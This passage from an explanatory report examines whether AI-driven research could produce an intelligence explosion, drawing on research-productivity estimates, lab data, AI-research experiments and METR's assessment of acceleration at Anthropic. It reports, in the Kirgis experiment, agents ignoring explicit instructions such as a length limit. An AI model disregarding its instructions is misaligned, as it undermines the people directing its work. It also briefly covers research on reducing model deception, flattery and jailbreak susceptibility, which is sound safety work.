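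An r of 5.2 would make each doubling of the transistor count take 43% less time than the last if each doubling also doubled the research workforce, but nobody has shown that doubling the transistors can double the research done. Chip research also needs clean rooms, prototypes and expensive machines, and the effort figure includes spending on all of these. Adding AI researchers could multiply the thinking without adding equipment. The calculation shows that r can be far above 1 in a field where research gets steadily harder, but it doesn't provide a value of r for AI software.

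### What counts as harder

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the paper, calls it odd to treat exponential growth as the baseline. It argues that chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so it was hardly surprising that the next doubling needed some 25 times as many researchers.

The OECD describes a similar dispute over corn. US agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, while yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels an acre each year, from about 100 bushels to about 150. Yearly growth therefore fell from 1.5% to 1%. Research productivity fell by a third on Bloom and colleagues' measure, which uses percentage growth, but didn't fall on the critics' measure, because the same effort kept producing the same absolute gain.

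The choice of yardstick affects whether ideas are "getting harder to find", but not the value of r. In Jones's equation, a fixed research workforce produces the same absolute gain every year only if β equals 1. Since λ is at most 1, r is then at most 1 as well. So even if the critics are right that corn research hasn't become harder, returns like those in corn would at best put AI at the threshold of r = 1. For r to exceed 1, a fixed research effort has to produce growing absolute gains. Chip research easily met this condition, since the last doubling added about 1.5 million times as many transistors as the first with eighteen times the effort.

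The choice of measure affects r. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) recommends measuring a technology in a way that eventually shows exponential growth when research effort grows exponentially. Transistor counts fit that description. There is no agreed measure of machine intelligence to test.

### The whole economy

For the US economy, Bloom and colleagues measured technology by total factor productivity, the part of output that the amount of labour and capital can't explain. Research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the early 2000s, yet productivity growth slowed somewhat, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41. They estimate that the US has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

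Their β for the economy is 3.4 in the 2017 version and, as Erdil and colleagues report, about 3.1 in the published one. If λ is 1, r is about 0.3. Their figures imply an r between 0.14 and 0.4 for most crops, and between about 0.6 and 1.1 for publicly traded firms.

If AI software research got harder as fast as research in the whole economy, self-improvement would slow down quickly. In the earlier model, with λ at 1 and β at 3.1, each doubling would take more than four times as long as the last. That would rule out the strong version, and the weak version would be possible only if self-improvement started very fast.

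But total factor productivity covers farms, hospitals and shops as well as laboratories, so its growth is weak evidence about any one kind of research. Feedback through the economy also differs from feedback through software, because a richer economy can build more chips and factories, which adds to the research workforce once machines do the research. The research group Epoch AI summarizes the work by Erdil and colleagues in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* It accepts low returns to research in the economy as a whole but still thinks that growth would probably accelerate if AI automated research while the supply of computing power also grew.

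The economy-wide estimate is also statistically weak. When Erdil and colleagues refitted the data, they got an r of about 0.25, but they couldn't rule out that measured research effort has no effect on productivity growth. Productivity and research effort rose together so closely that 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. Estimating r therefore requires assuming that the measured research caused the growth, which is reasonable but barely supported by these data.

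Research sometimes becomes more productive before it gets harder. In two categories of cancer research, Bloom and colleagues found that productivity rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s before declining. A similar early rise in AI research productivity could produce a burst of progress, which would be enough for the weak version of the hypothesis, even if r later settled below 1.

### Estimates for software

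Software research is closer to what an intelligence explosion would involve, but the data on it are more limited. The best come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers record how much each change improves its play. Erdil and colleagues converted gains in chess rating into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, with about 99 points equal to a doubling of efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes.

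The estimate of r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The threshold of 1 is only slightly more than one standard error above the estimate, so the data don't rule out accelerating growth.

Dividing the growth rate of Stockfish's efficiency (55% a year) by that of the number of tests (23%) would give an r of 2.4, which is very different from the fitted estimate. This shortcut works only when both quantities are growing exponentially at steady rates. If a fixed team were still making easy early gains, the shortcut would make r infinite, because effort would not be growing at all. Erdil and colleagues instead fitted Jones's equation to the whole record, allowing for random fluctuations and sudden jumps like the one in 2020, when Stockfish began using a neural network to evaluate positions. This error is less of a problem for Moore's law because transistor counts grew at a fairly constant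 rate for four decades.

Taken at face value, the Stockfish estimate counts against the strong version of the singularity hypothesis but hardly at all against the weak one. With Erdil and colleagues' best estimates of λ (0.39) and β (0.48), each doubling of efficiency would take only 6% longer than the last. Davidson and Houlden assume that AI able to replace human researchers would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. If efficiency had been doubling every six months, an eightfold speed-up would shorten the next doubling to about three weeks. Ten doublings would take about ten months, even with the 6% slowdown at each step. With a twofold speed-up, they would take a little over three years. Neither figure allows for a ceiling on efficiency.

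It's also unclear whether Stockfish is a good guide to AI research, because a test measures the use of computing power rather than time spent thinking. If the supply of chips were fixed, a laboratory with a thousand times as many AI researchers couldn't simply run a thousand times as many tests.

Erdil and colleagues studied four other kinds of software: computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), linear programming and programs that solve logical puzzles known as SAT problems. For each, they had only an average rate of improvement and a count of authors publishing relevant work. Their median estimate of r was above 1 in all four, but Epoch AI says none of these results was statistically significant, and it gives more weight to the Stockfish result. Some of the measures also fit the model badly. For example, the reinforcement learning data measure how much experience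 a system needs to learn, not how many copies of it a given chip can run.

### How fast AI software has improved

Estimates of r for AI depend on how quickly AI software has been improving, which varies widely by task and method. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson collected the figures in this table.

| What improved | Time for efficiency to double |
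|---|---|
| Running image-recognition systems, 2012–2017 | 15 months |
| Training image-recognition systems, 2012–2019 | 16 months |
| Training translation systems | 4 or 6 months, in two analyses |
| Training systems to play Go | 4 months |
| Training systems to play the video game Dota | 25 days |
| Learning Atari games from less data | 10–18 months |
| Training language models, 2012–2023 | 8 months (95% interval: 5–14) |
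| Running language models at equal performance, since November 2021 | 3.6 months |

Eth and Davidson give most weight to language models, but the two estimates for those differ by more than a factor of two. The faster one measures the price of running a model, which also falls when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits. The slower one leaves out improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompts and scaffolds. A single such improvement can help as much in a particular area as using five times the training compute. Eth and Davidson use an intermediate estimate of six months. They conclude that AI software has probably been improving faster than research effort has been growing, which puts r above 1.

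The range for training alone is wide enough to reverse this conclusion. If research effort doubled every 10 months and efficiency doubled every 8, r would be 1.25, but at the ends of the range it would be 2 or 0.7. Tadepalli's interval for the efficiency ratio also extends well above and below 1.

### The problem of measuring research effort

Research effort is even harder to measure than software progress. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* points out that counting papers in one area misses ideas from other areas of AI, while counting only a laboratory's own staff and computing power misses what it learns from outside research. Erdil and colleagues similarly note that the effort behind chess programs could mean the few people working on the best ones or everyone working on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrower group usually grows much faster. For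 the same progress, faster growth in effort means a lower r, as the figures for Intel show.

Leaving out computing power can bias estimates of r upwards. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates, possibly because better hardware lets researchers try more complex algorithms. If so, counting only researchers credits them with progress that came partly from more chips.

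Suppose that software efficiency doubles once a year and the number of researchers doubles every eighteen months. Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives an r of 1.5. But suppose effective research effort also depends on computing power for experiments, which doubles every six months. If each doubling of computing power adds 0.4 of a doubling to effective effort, and each doubling of the number of researchers adds 0.6, effective effort grows by 1.2 doublings a year, and r falls to 0.83. If computing power then stopped growing, each doubling of the number of researchers would produce only half a doubling of efficiency. The same record of progress can therefore suggest either an explosion or a rapid slowdown, depending on how much computing power contributed to it.

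AI systems now do some of the research. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) notes that the total computation behind each improvement can therefore rise while the human effort behind it falls. Progress can then speed up even though each improvement takes more work in total. In that case, productivity per human researcher would rise, but overall productivity could be falling once machine work is counted. Sunehag reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for cases where each system can make comparable further improvements with less work than its predecessor. This is stricter than requiring r to be above 1, which allows each doubling to take more work as long as the supply of work grows faster.

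Better records of past research would narrow the range for r, but they couldn't fully separate the effects of researchers and chips when both grew together. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* therefore recommends targeted experiments as the best way to make progress.

### Laboratory data on labour and computing power

Even with r above 1, a shortage of computing power for experiments could prevent an explosion if AI labour can't make up for it. Whitfill and Wu based their two estimates of the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour on 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

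The price of computing power fell sharply relative to researchers' wages over those years. If a laboratory responds by using much more computing power per employee, computing power and researchers are probably easy to substitute for each other. Whitfill and Wu therefore compared changes in computing power per employee with changes in relative prices. Their second specification also accounts for the growth of leading models, since larger models make each full-scale experiment more expensive.

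The table gives the estimated elasticity from each specification. Below 1, research effort eventually hits a limit, however much AI labour is available.

| Observations or method | Raw computing power | Experiments near frontier scale |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

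An elasticity below zero is impossible in the model, so the negative estimates are best read as zero. An elasticity of zero means that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as similar to their main results. But the estimate in the first specification falls to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, and their own model makes an explosion implausible below that threshold. The estimate is only about one standard error below 1, and with equal weights on labour and computing power it would still let research effort rise roughly 300-fold. That would leave plenty of room for the weak version, but the change shows how sensitive even the more favourable specification is to how prices are calculated.

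The data on computing power are the weakest part. Whitfill and Wu relied on a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This effectively fixes the number of frontier-scale experiments a laboratory could run, so the second specification has to estimate the effect of a quantity that doesn't vary in the data. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong. Their staff numbers also include people who don't do research.

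A commenter on an online version of the paper raised two further problems. Companies may have bought chips to serve customers or to prepare for automated research later, in which case their purchases don't show what research needed at the time. The elasticity may also change as AI labour grows far beyond the range of the data.

Records of each company's research computing would remove the need for the fixed ratio. Choosing between the two specifications would require finding out how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. Raw computing power is the better measure if they predict them well, and otherwise the number of full-scale experiments is. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure the elasticity directly.

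### Shrinking gains on a capped test

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) also argues that returns are diminishing, using scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects. He reports that the yearly gain in scores fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while yearly spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. He takes this as evidence that AI progress depends on ever larger inputs, which he thinks refutes the intelligence explosion hypothesis.

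Shrinking gains in a system's score can't show that progress is slowing, because no system can score above 100%. Suppose a system starts at 60% and halves its errors each year. It scores 80%, 90% and then 95%, so its yearly gains are 20, 10 and 5 points, although its error rate falls by the same proportion each time. The gains can shrink even while progress accelerates. If errors fall to half the previous year's number in the first year, a third in the second and a quarter in the third, the system scores 80%, 93.3% and 98.3%, with gains of 20, 13.3 and 5 points.

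Gains in test scores can shrink because progress is slowing or because scores are nearing the test's maximum, and the scores alone can't distinguish between the two. A test with a higher maximum, or a measure such as the computing power needed to reach a fixed score, would give a better indication.

The spending figures have a separate problem. El Louadi argues that each improvement should take less effort than the last during an intelligence explosion, but r can be above 1 even if it doesn't.

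The same spending would look very productive if progress were measured by the efficiency of training language models. Spending rose from $52 billion to $250 billion, which is 2.3 doublings. If training efficiency doubled every eight months over five years, it doubled 7.5 times, which would put r at about 3.3. This estimate is unreliable because total spending is a poor measure of research effort, and simply dividing efficiency doublings by spending doublings may be as misleading here as it was for Stockfish.

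## Tests of AI systems doing AI research, and the laboratories' own records

The historical values of r all describe research done by people. AI systems can close the feedback loop only if they can do that research themselves, and several groups now test this directly. Laboratories also publish records of how much of their work AI does, and in late 2026 METR spent eleven weeks examining one laboratory's internal data. In the tests, AI systems often beat skilled people at improving something a computer can score, but they are much worse at deciding what is worth improving. The records are harder to interpret, but they suggest that at least one laboratory has sped up.

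### Research with a score to improve

Each time Anthropic releases a Claude model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the original's correctness checks. The model repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code. According to Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

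Anthropic warns against treating Mythos Preview's 52-fold speedup as an estimate of how much AI could speed up real training, because the result depends on how inefficient the starting code was. The code that trains a leading AI system should have much less room for improvement, since teams of engineers have already worked on it for months. The comparison between models is more informative because they all started with the same code. Measured in doublings of speed, Opus 4 achieved 1.6, the human 2 and Mythos Preview 5.7. But Anthropic doesn't report how long the models worked or what a person could do in a week instead of a day.

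METR tested whether AI models could improve code that people had already optimized. The code came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition in which volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, 82 recorded improvements have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR started six AI models from the 78th record and let each spend up to $10,000 a run. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%.

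METR compares these gains with the cost of human work using an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and a person would achieve the same improvement. The AI system is better value only below that budget. From interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates, METR put the human cost at about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% increase in speed. The AI models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. At the human rate, $3,300 buys an improvement of about 1.3%, so even the best of the six models was cheaper than a person only for very small gains.

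The speed-ups of 52-fold and 1.5% differ mostly because the tests had different starting points. Once the easy improvements to a piece of code have been made, further progress has to come from ideas that nobody has tried, and a feedback loop that runs for many rounds depends on such ideas. METR's result on the speedrun isn't conclusive, though. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists an experiment by Prime Intellect in which a large automated search over training set-ups reportedly beat its human baseline, and laboratories have released stronger models since METR's test.

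AI agents, which use tools to work through tasks with little supervision, have also done well on research problems that are less like tuning. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings, and reached 97% after 800 cumulative hours at a cost of about $18,000. People chose the problem and devised the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

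Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues extended this kind of test to ten problems in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). Each problem is a kind of misbehaviour that public benchmarks already measure, such as deceiving users, flattering them or giving in to attempts to get round the model's safety training. The agents proposed training methods and data that would reduce the misbehaviour while largely preserving the model's general ability. Their strongest methods worked significantly better than leaving the model alone. The improvement carried over to a benchmark that the agents hadn't optimised for, to longer conversations and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

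For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans designed their methods in one shot while Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues judged the agents by their most successful attempts. More surprisingly, starting the agents off with the humans' ideas didn't help them, so on problems like these, at least, the agents didn't need guidance from experienced researchers.

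Unlike these problems, much of alignment research has no benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the field includes many vague tasks whose results are hard to check, so automated research on them could look convincing and still contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. This difficulty is less severe in research into making AI more capable, because a laboratory eventually finds out whether its new model is better.

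None of these tests covers the full cycle, in which an AI system produces a better AI researcher that then does the same. A model that makes training code faster frees some computing power, and an agent that makes another model less deceptive improves that model's behaviour without making it a better researcher.

### Research without a score

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research where a computer can't check the answer. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so agents couldn't look up the findings. An agent built on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, further computing credits for experiments and full web access. It had to produce a paper good enough for a top conference. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded its work as they would any other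 submission.

The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions. One paper scored 2 out of 6 overall and the other scored 1, and the authors rejected both without hesitation. They criticized poorly justified choices of data, conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence, and writing so dense that it was hard to tell what mattered. The papers did best on originality, where one scored 3 out of 4 and the other scored 2.

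Kirgis and colleagues also read the logs to see where the agents went wrong. The agents proposed directions much like those the human authors had taken, but rejected them after trying them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They submitted their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times. The reviewers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human authors raised later, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. Both finished with hours to spare and more than half of the $3,000 unspent. They also ignored explicit instructions, including the limit on the paper's length.

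Nearly all the same failures recurred when Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one of the papers with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the tools OpenAI built for it. This suggests that better tools would have prevented few of the failures.

Two papers are a small sample, and the authors knew that an AI system had written what they were grading. They might also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Anonymous review by a conference would avoid this bias, but when NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the process ran again. A company can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the successes. Two AI-written papers that Kirgis and colleagues mention, one accepted at a workshop and one at a main conference, are therefore weaker evidence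 than they seem.

The experiment is a fair test of one way the loop might work, in which researchers hand whole projects to agents and use the results. It doesn't measure how much faster people work when they make the decisions themselves and leave the engineering to AI. It also doesn't cover the newest models, though Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat it with Opus 5 and Fable 5, which are both newer than Opus 4.8.

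Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement by testing individual decisions. From records of its researchers' sessions with Claude between January and March 2026, it picked 129 moments at which a researcher had set off in an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. It favoured Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time and Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

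The 64% figure doesn't show that the model has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic chose moments at which the person had gone wrong. On a separate set of 127 moments at which the person's choice had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If these rates held for bad and good decisions generally, the model would win more than half the time only if more than two-thirds of a researcher's decisions were bad. The rise from 51% to 64% in five months is still evidence of improvement, since both models were tested on the same moments.

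### What the laboratories count

Tests take place under artificial conditions, but the feedback loop depends on what AI does in a working laboratory. Anthropic published an index of this in September 2026, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, and reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The label covers work that people still supervise, and Anthropic used its own models to decide what qualified. The futurist Ramez Naam points out in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, an essay from the same month, that Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of tasks on Anthropic's chart but completes none autonomously.

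AI can lead a rising share of the work without people doing less or the important parts going faster. *When AI builds itself* describes staff using Claude for jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, such as fixing long-neglected faults. If a laboratory completes 100 projects led by people and then adds 35 minor ones led by AI, AI leads 26% of the projects, but the original 100 take as long as before. The index would be better evidence of a feedback loop if it weighted each task by how much it contributed to the next model.

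In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. OpenAI based this judgment on its own measurements.

The data that OpenAI released on its internal research tasks look less impressive. Naam reports that on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human intervention 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 15 minutes, and July's results were close to the average for the period. The data don't contradict the claim about an intern, because OpenAI's definition allows for human direction and Naam counts only work done without help.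 Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed someone to step in.

If a project consists of ten tasks, each with an 86% success rate, and one failure ruins it, an agent has about a 22% chance of finishing without help. Agents can often improve these odds by noticing a failure and trying again, but the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied were bad at this.

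METR estimates that Mythos Preview can complete 80% of coding tasks that take people three hours. OpenAI's models reach the same success rate on tasks that take 15 minutes, one-twelfth as long. Naam concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than the benchmarks suggest, although he acknowledges that the tasks differ. Tadepalli's capability ratio depends on how fast METR's time horizon rises, so the lack of improvement in OpenAI's results is a bigger problem for it than their low level. But researchers tend to give a model harder work as they learn to trust it. If the 15-minute tasks in July were harder than those in January, the models could have improved even though their success rate stayed the same.

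The remaining records mostly concern code and opinions. More than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026 came from Claude, and a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. In a poll of 130 of its research staff in March, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. By October, users of its most capable internal model put the figure at about twelve on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

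METR puts little weight on such answers. In May, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people struggle to judge how much AI speeds them up. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also regards the October replies as very weak evidence because staff gave them with little thought in informal polls. Even if every answer were accurate, a twelvefold increase in a person's speed doesn't translate into the same increase for the company.

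Software development outside the laboratories provides direct evidence of that last point. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but raised the number of software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. Much of the extra code evidently was never released, or went into things that few people wanted. Anthropic met the same obstacle when its staff began producing more code and the people who review it became the bottleneck. It has since introduced an automated reviewer, and estimates that using it on every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot's website.

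### Whether progress has sped up

If AI is helping to build better AI, models should be improving faster than they did before it could help. Anthropic has tied part of its safety policy to a threshold for this, which Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. In a risk report published in August 2026, the company said it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold.

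It then invited METR to examine the claim. From mid-August to the end of October, METR reviewed test scores for released and unreleased models, data on training, computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about fifteen people. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, calculated only for Anthropic's models. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before.

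The result depends on the models and methods used. The table shows METR's figures beside two earlier estimates from Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports it publishes with new models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the figures for alternative methods, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, gives the figure for Opus 5.5.

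| Estimate | Pace of improvement relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | At least 1.5 times |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, with Anthropic's unreleased models included | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5–2.8) |
| METR, across different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with other laboratories' models included | 1.4 times |
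| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (plausibly 1.3–3) |

METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, three of which finished training between July and October. Thezvi concedes that, looking only at released models, one could see a single jump when Mythos Preview appeared and otherwise no change in pace.

METR gives several reasons why the figure could mislead. The index is built from tasks that are easy to check, where AI has improved most, so the gain in useful ability may be smaller. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the baseline years. On the other hand, if AI takes over more research tasks, progress could speed up further and the estimate would soon be too low. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a later review of public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026)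 report that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers the whole industry, is evidence against a general acceleration in 2026. Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. In September 2026 it estimated the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so the pace has been roughly constant since the speed-up. Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code before February 2025, so something other than AI doing research probably caused the near-doubling of the pace in 2024.

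The steady industry-wide figure is still compatible with METR's. Anthropic's unreleased models don't count towards the public index, and a laboratory catching up with its rivals can improve faster than the best score does. That would also explain why the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories.

### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration at Anthropic. Other causes, such as more staff, new data or a research breakthrough, may have started it, but METR thinks they can't explain why it has lasted. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, and that other factors were more important at the end of 2025.

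Most of the evidence for that 80% is not public. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers speed up. METR adds that much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. METR doesn't accept payment for its work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

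Together, the two estimates put Anthropic close to its threshold of a twofold speedup from AI, but they do not settle whether the company has crossed it. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI multiplies it by about 1.7. At the ends of METR's range, where progress is 1.3 or 3 times as fast as before, the same calculation gives 1.2 or 2.1.

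This may be why people who have read the same evidence describe it differently. METR agrees with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's opinion that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration then under way. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own reading of her colleagues' report, went further and said the threshold appears to have been crossed.

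### Whether the loop can sustain itself

AI can double the pace of research without producing sustained acceleration. Naam estimates that the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger than it is now to sustain itself, and stronger still to produce runaway acceleration.

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises the assumptions behind Naam's estimate. Naam assumes that AI can so far automate only short stretches of research, as the OpenAI data suggest, that each gain in capability brings a smaller speed-up than the last, and that faster progress takes exponentially more computing power and money. He also saw no sign, when he wrote in September, that progress was accelerating. METR's report two months later weakens this last point, at least for Anthropic, but has less bearing on the others. Naam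 expects fully autonomous self-improvement to arrive at some point, but he doubts that it will run away without a major conceptual breakthrough, because he thinks returns would keep diminishing even if AI did all the research.

Cunningham and colleagues also judge that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but they think it is much closer to that point than Naam does, and getting stronger. Engineers report a gain of about 9% per index point, and a self-sustaining loop requires 15%, so the loop would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger. Much of the difference from Naam's estimate could be due to engineers overstating their gains. If they overstate them threefold, the true gain is 3% per point and the loop would need to be five times stronger, which is the bottom of Naam's range. A threefold exaggeration is plausible, given METR's criticism of such reports.

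Naam's follow-up essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, examines experiments in which many agents work on a problem in parallel. More agents solve more problems in a given time, but on harder problems the benefit of each additional agent falls quickly and may disappear. At least for hard problems, this counts against the usual assumption that the useful workforce grows in direct proportion to computing power. Naam notes that few such experiments exist. They also test agents on one problem at a time, whereas a laboratory has thousands of separate questions to divide among them.

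The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noahpinion also describes, accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely but does not rule it out.

METR also checked whether bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data would stop further progress at Anthropic over the following twelve months. It found no evidence that they would, but it isn't confident of this and changed its mind several times during the assessment. Anthropic removed the detailed analysis from the public report.

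The figures that remain public are weak evidence of one bottleneck. If staff really do work twelve times faster with AI, and AI is responsible for the whole doubling of pace, then the work that AI speeds up must have taken about 55% of the original time, since 0.45 + 0.55/12 is about 0.5. Even if AI did this work instantly, research would go only 2.2 times as fast as it did without AI. Further acceleration would require AI to take over the other 45%, which presumably includes much of the judgement that the agents lacked in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues. If staff exaggerate their speed-up, the calculation is more favourable to the loop. At a true speed-up of three times, AI would already be helping with 75% of the work, and doing that part instantly would make research four times as fast as it was without AI.

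METR found that Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. Davidson and Houlden's median assumption is an eightfold speed-up once AI can replace researchers, so a doubling is a large effect while people still run the process. It is also well short of their threshold for an explosion, which is ten years of progress in a short period. Two years of progress in one year is at the lower edge of what the weak version of the singularity hypothesis describes, and whether it qualifies depends on how dangerous the added abilities are.

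The strong version requires the pace to keep rising. So far, METR's data show one change of slope, around October 2025, which is equally consistent with a lasting one-time increase in pace and the start of a continuing acceleration. If the pace stays doubled, Anthropic will make as much progress in the next twelve months as it would have made in about two years at the old rate, or in four years if AI doubles the pace again at the start of that period.

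## What researchers and forecasters expect

*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes how observers disagree about where the same automation leads. Some see the early stages of Good's feedback loop, while others see tools for work that people still direct, comparable to modern programming languages or spreadsheets, which made people faster without setting off an intelligence explosion.

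Expert opinion can help decide between these readings if the experts have seen evidence that others haven't, as laboratory staff have, but it adds much less if they all rely on the same few estimates of r.

### A survey from 2023

The broadest survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), is already out of date. The research group AI Impacts ran it in 2023, questioning 2,778 researchers who had published at top AI venues. The group combined 774 answers to one question into a forecast that gave a 50% chance of the full automation of labour by 2116. Its 2022 survey had put that date at 2164.

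The forecast date moved 48 years earlier in a single year, so it is not a firm estimate. If the second forecast was the better one, that is one reason to suspect that experts have underestimated AI progress. But forecasters have also overestimated it. In 1993, Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and it had not arrived by 2023.

### Twenty-five interviews

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with a much smaller group, 25 researchers, about the reasons for their views. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier AI companies and four had previously. Nine were academics, from PhD students to professors, and the other five came from nonprofits and other companies.

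Almost all of the 25 participants in a study by Field and colleagues accepted that AI systems might one day improve themselves without human help. (The paper mentions one exception in one passage but two in another.) Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

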